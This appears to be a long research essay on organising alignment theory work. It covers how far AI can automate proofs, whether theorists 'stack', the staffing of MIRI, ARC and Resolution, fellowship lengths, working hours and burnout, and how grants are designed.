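| Specified technical tasks | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Finding a new proof strategy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory |
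| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a doubling of speed, but no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa also tentatively estimated that automation of well-specified mathematical and theoretical work would lag 6 to 12 months behind automation of experiments on models. The estimate rested mainly on comparing benchmark scores in mathematics and programming. The proofs of October and November suggest it was too cautious, since AI systems were finding new strategies for famous problems within eight months. They provide much less evidence about formalisation, because people had already stated those problems precisely.

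Some signs suggest that AI can invent concepts as well as use them. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof of the unique games conjecture relies on a completely new and bizarre kind of code. But that code only had to make the proof work, and Lean could confirm that it did. Idrissi, who values new concepts more than solved problems, has seen little sustained theory-building from the models he uses.

Suppose that an alignment theorist spends half of their time on formalisation, 30 percent on proofs and calculations, and 20 percent on judging which questions matter. If AI made the proofs and calculations instant and changed nothing else, the theorist would work 1.4 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of formalisation, as Africa suggests it might, the theorist would work 2.2 times as fast. Once proofs are instant, even a modest improvement in finding definitions would help this theorist more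 than any further improvement in proving theorems.

Africa thinks better ways of checking definitions could suddenly speed this up, for example tools that quickly turn a formal definition into testable predictions. ARC's work on random networks is a partial example. Its researchers still have to decide what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, but when a proposed explanation yields an estimate of the network's average output, they can run the network to see how close the estimate is.

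## How should alignment theory be staffed?

Even if AI systems do most of the proofs, people will still have to find the right definitions, and someone has to decide how many people to hire and how to organise them. Nate Soares, a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks hiring more theorists brings a solution only slightly closer. He argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people couldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

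### The "don't stack" argument

Soares noticed that strong new researchers usually start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. In his view, Paul Christiano's research programme and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, didn't help each other, and another theorist, John Wentworth, didn't speed up either programme when he arrived. Soares guessed that helpers and administrative support could make one research leader about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and had failed. He doesn't blame anyone for this, because there are so many possible approaches, and so few people with a promising intuition, that each new person will probably choose a new direction.

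This is one person's impression of about half a dozen researchers, and it is subject to a selection effect. Soares was looking at people with enough vision to pursue a promising direction of their own. A talented theorist who joins Christiano's programme and speeds it up doesn't become known as a founder, so a list of founders will make it seem that nobody joins anyone else's programme.

Soares makes a related argument about serial time. Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Twenty people would then need 50 years, while either forty or four hundred would need 25.

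The numbers are only an illustration, but Soares thinks theory contains long pieces of work like these. A field often forms around slightly wrong concepts, and it may take a new generation, trained in those concepts but young enough to abandon them, to find better ones. He gives Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of work that needed someone to withdraw and think for years. Both men had important collaborators, though, so the examples are better evidence that such work takes years than that colleagues can't shorten it.

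### Separate directions as a portfolio

Even if researchers don't speed each other up, several directions can produce a solution sooner than one, because the fastest might be much faster than the average. Soares's simplest example excludes this by assuming that every direction would succeed after exactly 30 years. The table compares that assumption with two others, in which a single direction still takes 30 years on average, but some or all of that time is a random wait with the same chance of success every year.

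| Independent directions | Each takes exactly 30 years | Each takes 10 years plus a random wait averaging 20 | Each takes a random wait averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 3 |

In the last column, four researchers who never speak to each other finish in a quarter of the time one would take. The middle column is probably more realistic. The first few extra directions help a lot, but adding more never brings the time below the ten-year minimum.

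Many research directions will never succeed, which strengthens the case for a portfolio. If each has a 10 percent chance, ten independent ones have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. That chance is lower if the directions share a weakness. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that otherwise each has a 20 percent chance. Each direction alone still has a 10 percent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 45 percent. An organisation that hires ten people for their different intuitions should therefore avoid training them all to think alike.

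Some theoretical work can also be divided among people. Once someone has found the right framework, others can prove lemmas, work out cases and test the results on real models at the same time. ARC's search for explanations of neural networks has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists could settle without adopting ARC's whole programme. This is consistent with Soares's view that finding the framework is the slow part, but it means that the number of people a project can use changes as it matures.

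### Evidence from mathematics

Polymath is the boldest test of stacking in mathematics. It began when Timothy Gowers proposed that many mathematicians solve problems together on a public website, each making small contributions. According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), several of the projects stalled after promising starts. Their first ideas ran into obstacles that nobody could get past, and too few people were still taking part to keep the projects going.

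The project on prime numbers went much better. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The Polymath participants reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and a second round of the project, which he joined, reached 246. So the group was very good at improving existing arguments, while the new methods came from individuals. Soares would predict roughly this, though it is only one case.

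Groups can also find errors quickly. When Vinay Deolalikar claimed a proof that P ≠ NP, mathematicians checked it together in the Polymath format and reached a strong consensus that it was probably beyond repair. Lean now does much of this checking for formal proofs, so an alignment theorist needs colleagues mainly to criticise definitions and assumptions.

Larger studies measure papers and citations. *Team size matters* (2014) cites research that links bigger teams with more papers, and co-authored papers with more citations. In *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019), a collaboration four times as large produced roughly twice as many papers, each with roughly twice as many citations. Total citations therefore also rose roughly fourfold, so citations per person stayed about the same.

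These results don't refute Soares, because his claim is about how soon one particular problem gets solved. Four theorists working on four different problems could quadruple the number of papers without solving any problem sooner.

Mathematicians mostly work in very small teams. *Collaboration Effect by Co-Authorship on Academic Citation and Social Attention of Research* (2022) reports that two authors is most common for most types of mathematics paper, followed by three and then one. Across all fields, each additional co-author was associated with a smaller gain in citations than the one before.

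Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled how the quality of research depends on the size of the group, which can be a department or institute much larger than a team of co-authors. They concluded that interactions between members matter more than the members' average ability, that small groups should grow until they reach a critical mass, and that funders should then favour medium-sized groups over large ones. However, *Academic research groups* (2015), which builds on their model, acknowledges that several citation analyses found no sign of a critical mass. It also acknowledges that groups may grow because they are good, and that brilliant people still work alone, especially in pure mathematics.

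Another reason to doubt that theory groups benefit from being very large is the time members need to talk to each other. If everyone in a group of five talks with each colleague for half an hour a week, each person spends two hours on this. In a group of sixty, each person would spend more than 29 hours, which is more time than most professors have for research. A large organisation therefore has to divide into smaller teams, and its size then helps only if the teams have something to offer each other.

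### MIRI's agent-foundations team

For years MIRI was the best-known employer of people working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Some of its appointments lasted many years. In late 2024 its staff page still listed Benya Fallenstein, who joined the research team in 2014, as a full-time researcher.

The agent-foundations team had left MIRI by then. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to yield significant results in the time available. Senior staff considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. They instead decided to part ways at the end of June 2024, and the members, including Scott Garrabrant, were to continue as independent researchers.

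Abram Demski, another member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, seeking funding* that the process leading up to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI also tried a much larger research effort in 2020 and 2021. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called that effort an ambitious project with many people that resulted in essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet. The employee also said that the agent-foundations team had produced a lot of good research. This fits the view that adding theorists to a project doesn't increase its output proportionally, but it is one employee's opinion, and the two efforts probably differed in much more than size.

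### ARC and Resolution

ARC has stayed small, and in September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. The researchers all work on one agenda, which shows that strong theorists don't always pursue separate ones. Nobody knows how much faster the five of them make progress than Christiano would alone.

Resolution takes the opposite approach. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus launched the nonprofit in 2026. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on a portfolio of theoretical and experimental approaches. To keep the advantages of small teams, it gives control over direction, culture and hiring to a handful of research directors, who report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist.

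Resolution's founders disagree with Soares and think that different research directions can help each other. One of their examples is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Game theory might show that the best strategy in a debate is honest, but this is useless if training never reaches that strategy. Learning theory could show whether it does. They also argue that if groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, there will be very few rounds of exchange.

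The founders base this claim partly on their experience of working together before they merged, which is better than speculation but still their own account. Outsiders will be able to check it by looking for results that people from different divisions produced together. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, part of the grant depends on hiring success, so the organisation has a reason to grow quickly whether or not its researchers stack.

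Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five members: Gillen himself, Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Like MIRI's leaders, Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, but he considers it worth continuing.

### Fellowships

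Most newcomers enter the field through short fellowships. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) runs the best-known one for people from other disciplines, which is still called PIBBSS. The fellowship gives each fellow a mentor in AI safety, takes about 20 researchers at a time and has had more than 73 alumni since 2022. PrincInt also offers longer posts jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto.

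Iliad's *Announcing* describes a taught course for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, which can lead to a mentored fellowship that Iliad runs with PrincInt. Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group with British government funding, advertised a fellowship in 2026. ARC takes visiting researchers year-round, and most of its permanent staff started that way.

| Position | Length |
|---|---|
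| Iliad course | 1 month |
| ARC visiting researcher | usually 10 weeks |
| Dovetail fellowship | 10 weeks, longer if funds allow |
| Iliad fellowship | 3 months |
| PIBBSS fellowship | about 3 months |
| Fields Institute postdoctoral post | 2 years |

There is a large gap between three months and two years, and only one of these positions is on the far side of it.

### Long or short appointments

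Ten weeks could be long enough to settle a toy problem, but it is far too short for the years of work in Tao's storyline. At Xu's pace of a day or two for each of four activities, 50 working days allow for roughly six to twelve rounds of the whole research loop.

People on short appointments also spend a large share of their time learning. If a newcomer needs six weeks to understand a research programme well enough to contribute, ten people who each stay for ten weeks do 40 weeks of research between them, while one person who stays for 100 weeks does 94.

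Mentors lose time as well. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes how ARC supervises fellows from MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. A theorist mentoring two fellows would spend two to six hours a week in these meetings, out of perhaps twenty available for research.

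Short appointments let an organisation try out many people. It is hard to tell from an interview who will do well on a problem that has no precise statement yet, and hiring the wrong person for several years is an expensive mistake. ARC is willing to hire directly for permanent positions but sets a much higher bar.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that ten weeks is too short to develop people who can connect exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thinks 12 to 24 months would be ideal. This is an opinion, though he has a reason to defend ten-week programmes. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She attributed this to theory that lacked feedback from experiments, rather than to the length of the fellowship. If she is right, a longer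 fellowship without such feedback would mostly give people more time to pursue mistaken ideas.

No study compares short and long appointments in alignment theory. The careers of former fellows can't settle the question, because the programmes select promising people who might have done well anyway. A ten-week trial, followed by an offer of at least two years to the best people, seems sensible because it keeps most of the benefits of both short and long appointments. But some organisations still have to take on beginners. Resolution's founders say they don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship, and admit that this could reduce opportunities for such people. Gillen's plan to hire interns later would be a partial exception.

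A long appointment also has to be secure to be worth having. Demski lost research time because of a decision about the team's future, and a two-year contract that is reviewed every year could cause the same loss at each review.

### Pairs or solitary work

Suppose two theorists each have a 10 percent chance a year of solving a problem alone. If they work on separate problems, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent. To match this by working together on one problem, they would need nearly twice the chance that either has alone. If only one of the two problems matters, working together is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving that problem above 10 percent. So a group should separate its theorists when it has many equally promising directions and put them together when one direction is clearly best.

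Hardy and Littlewood show that a pair can work extremely well together for decades, but people who collaborated badly tended to stop and don't appear in histories of mathematics. The link between collaboration and publishing in the survey of prolific professors is slightly better evidence that collaboration helps, but prolific people also attract collaborators.

Andrew Wiles, the usual example in favour of working alone, spent years in secret on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reviewer then found a serious gap in it, which Wiles repaired with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. Alignment theorists have even more reason to show their work to others early, because bad definitions are hard to catch.

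People who are paired can still do most of their thinking alone. ARC expects a typical MATS fellow to spend about a quarter of their time working with others or learning about other people's research. No experiment shows that a quarter is the right amount.

### Part-time theorists with university posts

The case for hiring professors part-time is that very few people have the right training, and many of them already have good jobs. Demand from universities and other institutions seems high. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, and announced 60 grantees. A professor with a permanent post also still has a job if an alignment organisation changes its strategy, as MIRI did.

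Whether a half-time theorist does half as much as a full-time one depends on their other work. Someone who can manage only 20 concentrated hours a week could in principle fit all of them into a half-time post and spend the rest of the week on administration. This fails if teaching uses up the same capacity for concentration, as it seems to for Tao. A professor who continues an old research programme alongside the new one is also slowed by switching between them.

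Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research full-time at Timaeus, and is now one of Resolution's founders. Christiano runs ARC while also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither example shows which arrangement produces more. A part-time post seems best suited to a well-defined problem in the professor's own field, such as one of ARC's conjectures in complexity theory, since finding the framework is harder to do part-time.

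### Assistants

Assistants give existing theorists more time instead of adding new directions, so they don't need to stack in Soares's sense to be useful. The Boise State faculty spent about eight hours a week on email. If an assistant took over half of that for each of five researchers, they would gain a total of 20 hours a week, as much as one American professor expects to spend on research.

Theorists at a small nonprofit have fewer committees and students than professors do, so an assistant might save them less time. A theorist whose mornings are full of administration could use the freed hours for concentrated work, but one who already does four good hours of it a day might only gain a free afternoon. Soares guesses that support could double a leader's speed, but he includes research helpers as well as administrators and gives no measurements.

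Organisations have created several jobs of this kind. PrincInt's *Principles of Intelligence is hiring* advertised in 2026 for a director to run the PIBBSS fellowship from selection to supervision, and for a research manager in London to plan and evaluate projects. The research manager had to know enough mathematics and machine learning to supervise the fellows, and so would relieve mentors of some supervision as well as paperwork. Such people are harder to find than administrators, and some of them could be doing research instead.

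## How should an alignment theorist's working week be arranged?

An assistant can free up hours for a theorist, who then has to decide whether to spend them working or resting. Some people in AI safety think powerful AI could arrive so soon that researchers should work much longer weeks now, even at the risk of burning out. Their argument is strongest for well-defined projects that will end within a year or two, and most alignment theory isn't like that.

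### Working longer in an emergency

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to fix a problem, but not someone who has a year. Working overlong hours at a dull job makes sense for someone who will otherwise lose their home, because they know that paying the mortgage will save it. Salamon thinks nobody has such an accurate plan for AI risk, so she advises most people to build general abilities, keep their hobbies and friendships, and avoid burning out.

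Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that mainly does experimental work, disagreed in a comment. He thought a reasonable number of people are good enough to hire if they can consistently work 60 hours a week, but not if they work only 35. He suggested that such people should perhaps try working 60 hours, even if they might burn out and give up alignment for good. The case is stronger if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for example because many more people will soon join the field. He said he wasn't confident about any of this.

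Salamon agreed that if all that mattered were one engineering project lasting a year or two, people would probably produce more working 60 hours a week than 35. But she expected AI to take longer than that, and thought that people who keep learning become more useful. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but in 2022 she still didn't think she was negligible. She also pointed out that an organisation that turns down one candidate hires the next, so it loses only the difference between them. She thought alignment needed people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and expected people who work 35 hours to notice this more often.

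Whether long weeks increase a theorist's total output depends on how much time is available, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that long weeks raise yearly output by 20 percent, but that at the end of each year the theorist has a 15 percent chance of burning out and leaving for good. With ordinary weeks, the theorist always stays. These percentages are invented, and the table measures output in years of ordinary work.

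| Years in which the work still matters | Output with ordinary weeks | Output with long weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Long weeks are the better choice if the work matters for three years or less. Such a short deadline is easier to defend now than it was in 2022, so Salamon's case depends more on her other test. If long weeks raised output by only 5 percent, they would be the worse choice even over two years. For a theorist who runs out of concentration after about four hours a day, the gain may be closer to 5 percent than to 20.

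### What four hours a day adds up to

A doctoral student in philosophy calculated that four hours of effective work a day, five days a week, comes to 320 hours over a 16-week term. Using a friend's records of how long it took to write a paper for one of the top three philosophy journals, the student estimated that a skilled person who works two hours a day and takes weekends off should produce about two very good papers a year. With four weeks of holiday, that is 480 hours a year, or 240 per paper.

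The student also calculated that adding two hours every other day would gain 80 hours a term, a two-week holiday would lose 40, and burning out for the whole term would lose all 320. The student concluded that the extra hours aren't worth the risk of burnout.

This doesn't quite follow from the numbers. If burnout means losing one term of work, the longer schedule produces more unless it raises the risk of burnout by more than 20 percentage points per term. If burnout means losing a whole year, the threshold falls to about 8 points, and to 4 if the extra hours are also only half as productive. Nobody knows how much the longer schedule actually raises the risk.

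One reader asked whether the student had tried working six hours or two. The student had managed six fairly consistently when highly motivated and free of other duties, but found that hard to sustain with a busier schedule, and wasn't very confident that other people couldn't do it. The figure for a top paper also came from only one friend. A similar estimate for alignment theory would be even less reliable, because nobody can say how many hours finding a good definition takes.

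### Burnout and leaving research

Evidence from academics suggests that long hours alone only weakly predict who wants to leave research. Kuwahara, Minoura and colleagues (2025), in *Work hours, appraisal at work, and intention to leave*, surveyed 3,139 medical researchers in Japan. The share who wanted to give up research stayed between about 10 and 12 percent for those working 40 to 99 hours a week, and was 14 percent for those working less and 15.5 percent for those working 100 hours or more. Feeling undervalued made a much larger difference. Of those who thought their workplace did not properly appreciate their research, 23 percent wanted to leave, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

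This doesn't show that an 80-hour week is harmless. The survey covered a single point in time, so it missed people who had already left because of their hours, and those still working 80 hours may have been unusually able to cope. More than a third of the respondents also spent at most a tenth of their effort on research.

Burnout predicts leaving better than hours do. According to *Reasons clinical education directors intend to leave their jobs*, each extra point on a burnout score nearly tripled the odds that a clinical director had considered leaving academia, and doubled them for other faculty. *Association between Burnout, Job Dissatisfaction and Intention to Leave among Medical Researchers* (Mat Rifin and Danaee, 2022) also linked burnout to wanting to leave among 133 researchers in Malaysia. But wanting to leave may make the same work more exhausting.

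People who work on AI safety report a lot of strain. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, described a 2026 survey to the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and some of them worked on other causes, such as animal welfare. 68 percent had trouble switching off after work, 59 percent had some experience of burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents were volunteers, and people with problems may have been more likely to answer.

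Readers of Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) disagreed about whether the main cause of poor mental health was the thought of catastrophe or the ordinary insecurity of a career made up of ten-week fellowships. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a newcomer to a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area who burned out quickly, though their workload didn't seem to explain it. People in that community often discuss AI over lunch, at home with their housemates and at parties. If this constant exposure is the problem, a shorter working week will help only if people spend the extra time on something other than AI.

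### Hours that alignment researchers report

Siebe (2021), in *How much do you (actually) work?*, asked people how many hours they worked, excluding breaks and distractions. Shlegeris, who happened to be timing himself that week, estimated about 47 hours a week, with perhaps four hours of deep work on a weekday. He had typically worked 37 hours a week in his previous job at MIRI. He explained that his new work felt more tractable, that he had more responsibility and that managing people tired him less. Much of the increase may therefore have come from easier work.

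Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, tracked his time to the minute for several years. Of the roughly 70 hours a week he spent in the office, about 40 were "real work", or closer to 60 if he counted meetings and work conversations.

A later discussion, Rockwell's *How many hours is your standard workweek?* (2022), drew a wider range of answers. Jay Bailey, a software engineer who was learning alignment, worked about 20 productive hours a week and found it hard to focus for longer. Another person reported 84 hours but thought only 50 to 60 of them were productive, not counting calls. When somebody else reported 75, Habryka offered to bet that a proper breakdown would give a total at least 20 percent lower. The person replied that they had already corrected for this. When they first tracked their time, they found they worked about 35 percent less than they would have said.

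None of these people described doing mainly theory, but their accounts are still useful because several reported their focused hours separately, and these were well below their total working hours.

### Why engineering may bear longer weeks

Some AI companies expect far longer hours. The Pulse's *Crazy-hours culture at AI startups* (2025) reports that some have adopted a version of "996" (9am to 9pm, six days a week), and that the startup Cognition expects at least 80 hours. These are employers' expectations, and they don't measure how much the last twenty hours produce. *Crunch Mode* (2025) argues that even in software, most people do best in the long run on about 40 hours a week.

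An engineer can get more from a late evening than a theorist can. Much engineering work has predictable steps, and a failed test often reveals a tired person's mistake by the next morning, whereas a tired theorist's bad definition may go unnoticed for months. Waiting for results from experiments on models also gives people some rest during a long day.

Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, gives a related reason. People working on the long-term future can't be sure whether they are helping or doing harm, so they need to judge their own work well. Pushing very hard makes them more likely to look for reasons to continue and leaves them less time to reconsider. Schmied supports this last claim mainly by calling it well known in psychology, and doesn't claim to know how much weight the argument deserves. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, a researcher who builds language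 models describes a similar effect in engineering, writing that overwork leads to narrower and less creative approaches.

A theorist who feels the urgency can start by lengthening the routine part of the week, such as writing up results.

### A sample week

Suppose a theorist is looking for a definition of "explanation" that would distinguish the safe diamond from the tampered camera. Their second problem, which probably doesn't depend on the same missing idea, is to find a way around Thornley's shutdown theorem. Each weekday morning has two blocks of 105 minutes, with half an hour between them.

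| Day | Morning (9:00–10:45 and 11:15–1:00) | Afternoon (2:00–5:30) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Definition | Worked examples, requests to AI systems, email |
| Tuesday | Definition | Group meeting, mentoring |
| Wednesday | Definition | Writing up, email |
| Thursday | Definition, or shutdown problem if stuck | Calls with co-authors, reading |
| Friday | Same problem as Thursday | Email, plans for Monday |
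| Saturday | Free, or some light reading | Free |
| Sunday | Free | Free |

This comes to 35 working hours, half of them spent on concentrated work. By Wednesday lunchtime, the theorist has tried three definitions, and the same counterexample rules out all three. They write half a page on what failed and where to start again, then spend Thursday and Friday mornings on the shutdown problem. On Monday they return to the definition after four days away from it, having given up only two mornings. If the definition had been going well, they would have kept working on it instead of switching to the shutdown problem.

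In the next table, "supported" means someone has measured the effect on demanding mental tasks. "Plausible" means the evidence comes from a different kind of work, short puzzles, or theorists' self-reports.

| Element | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks without interruptions | Supported | Interruptions harm tasks in which people hold several things in mind |
| A note on where to resume | Supported | Leroy and Glomb's experiments, on short tasks |
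| Blocks of just under two hours | Plausible | Habits of Tao, Littlewood and the Berlin violinists |
| Three and a half concentrated hours a day | Plausible | Many mathematicians report three to five |
| Hard problems in the morning | Plausible | Littlewood's experience, after years of preferring nights |
| Meetings and email in the afternoon | Plausible | They no longer split a block |
| A second problem for when the first is stuck | Plausible | Breaks help a little with short puzzles |
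| A free day | Plausible | Munitions workers produced less in weeks with Sunday work |
| Switching after three days | Guesswork | About when Xu starts to worry |
| 35 hours in total | Guesswork | Nobody has measured this for theorists |

Someone who thinks best at night should move the blocks to the night. If an AI company needed an answer within a month, the theorist could add two blocks on Saturday mornings, which would give 20 percent more concentrated time and still leave Sunday free.

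### A trial for a small group

In *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager wants people who do their best work at 60 hours a week to work 60, and those who do it at 40 to work 40, with the focus on output. This is harder in theory, because nobody can judge a theorist's output from a few weeks of ordinary observation. A group could instead run a trial. Suppose that eight theorists want to compare the 35-hour week with a 50-hour one:

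1. They divide 24 weeks into three pairs of four-week periods, with a few days off between periods so that tiredness carries over less.
2. In each pair of periods, everyone works one period on each schedule. A coin toss picks four people to start with the long weeks, while the other four start with the short ones. If a much better AI model comes out halfway through, it then helps both schedules.
3. Everyone logs concentrated work as they start and stop, since people remember their hours badly. They also record total hours, sleep and a weekly rating of strain.
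4. At the end of each period, everyone writes a page on what they have learned, including examples settled, definitions ruled out and lemmas proved. They note which parts AI did.
5. Two months after the trial, when some of the bad ideas have had time to fail, an outside theorist reads each person's pages in pairs and picks the period with more progress. The reader doesn't know which schedule was which.

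This gives 24 comparisons. If the schedules were equally good, each would win about 12. One would have to win at least 18 to pass the usual statistical test. The trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the better schedule's true win rate were four in five. It would miss a gain of a few percent, so several groups would need to pool their results to find one.

Counting papers would not work. Eight theorists who each publish two papers a year would produce about seven in 24 weeks, and most of those would come from work done before the trial. People could also raise the count by splitting one result into two papers.

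Four-week periods are too short to measure the risk of burnout, which can take much longer to develop. Anyone whose strain keeps rising should go back to the shorter week, even if it spoils the comparison. Shlegeris recommends tracking time for at least a week a year, but warns that it tempts him into bad decisions that make him work more. The group should therefore keep individual totals private until the trial ends.

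## How should alignment theory be paid for?

A theorist whose funding runs out in three months has to spend part of that time looking for more, and has good reason to pick a problem that will produce results soon. A funder can pay for hours, results, or several years of freedom to think. Evidence from biology suggests long-term funding that allows for failure helps outstanding scientists produce more important work, but nobody appears to have tested this on theorists.

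### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is an American charity that funds biomedical scientists at their own universities. It chooses people rather than projects and lets them change direction. In the 1990s its appointments lasted five years, and it usually renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointments got reduced funding for a while so they could look for other money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically gave three- to five-year grants for projects described in advance, and was less forgiving if a project failed.

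In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes investigators before the Hughes appointments, for example in age and publications. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

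Appointment as a Hughes investigator raised the number of papers researchers published by about 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. They were also more likely to move into new topics.

Suppose a scientist on ordinary grants would publish 100 papers, two of them hits. With Hughes funding, the same scientist would publish 139 papers, about four of them hits, so a paper's chance of being a hit would rise from 2 percent to 2.8 percent.

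HHMI may have been good at choosing people who were about to do their best work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues think the increase in flops is evidence against this, because they would expect more flops from people taking more risks but fewer from rising stars. But flops rose by about as much as papers in general, so the HHMI investigators may have published more of everything, with a larger share of hits.

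The study also can't show which part of the funding helped. Hughes grants were larger, lasted longer and had fewer restrictions. Biologists can use the extra money to hire staff and buy equipment, which help them produce papers, while a theorist needs little beyond a salary. Citations are also a better measure of success in biology than in alignment theory, where a paper with a wrong definition can be cited often.

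### Money or time

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) uses a survey of 4,175 American professors to separate the length of a grant from its size. Each professor considered an imaginary grant with a random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. They then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The list included working faster and taking on riskier projects.

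Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of professors who chose speed by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. It also made tenured professors about 3 points more likely to choose riskier projects, but made those without tenure between 3 and 4 points less likely to do so.

Few alignment theorists outside universities have anything like tenure, so a longer grant may not make them bolder unless they also expect to have a job when it ends. However, a theorist at a nonprofit doesn't have to satisfy a tenure committee within a few years, as an untenured professor does however long the grant is.

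Professors with larger grants were more likely to expect to expand existing projects, while those with smaller grants were more likely to expect to try new directions. This is mildly encouraging for theory, which can start with small grants. All of these effects were small, and they don't show what the professors actually did.

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham offered each professor a short grant and asked how much money would make a longer one equally attractive. They assumed that the value of a grant of *A* dollars lasting *D* years is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), and estimated γ at about 0.77. This means that a 1% increase in money adds more than three times as much value as a 1% increase in length. The average professor would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year. Those whose research needs little funding would give up about $63,000, and those whose research needs the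 most would give up about $52,000.

The median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years. By the formula, the average professor would find $243,000 over six years just as good. But most professors already have a salary. A theorist without a university post who lives on the grant would go from $100,000 a year to $40,500. They can't make this trade, so a longer grant has to be proportionally larger for them.

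Small, long grants are rare. Myers and Tham found that fewer than 1.5 percent of the more than 222,000 grants awarded to these universities from 2000 to 2012 lasted over six years and totaled less than $1 million. A grant covering one theorist's salary for seven years would often fit that description.

### Time spent on grants

Applying for grants takes time away from research. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants to two British research councils. They estimated that applications, including failed ones, cost the equivalent of 13 percent of the money awarded, and that applicants bore 89 percent of this cost. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on a proposal. The median was 28 days for fellowships from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds mathematics, though only 19 people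 answered. About 19 percent of those fellowship applications succeed, so applicants together spend roughly 147 days for each fellowship awarded.

Some of this time is useful. About 80 percent of the applicants who replied said that working on their applications had advanced or refined their thinking. But only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about applications may have been more likely to answer.

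*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists. Lead applicants remembered spending an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and those who spent longer were no more likely to succeed. For a theorist with 20 hours a week for research, 116 hours is almost six weeks of research time. The figure may be a little high because it relies on memory. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, a scientist who timed several proposals found that each took 80 to 100 hours, and that resubmitting an old one was barely quicker than writing a new one.

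At a success rate of 20 percent, someone who applies once a year has a 51 percent chance of winning nothing in three years. The odds also depend on past success. In von Hippel and von Hippel's survey, 17 of the 35 people who had recently won grants were funded in 2012, compared with one of the 15 who had not. The numbers are small, and the earlier winners may have been better scientists, but the gap suggests that newcomers' chances are much lower than the published rate.

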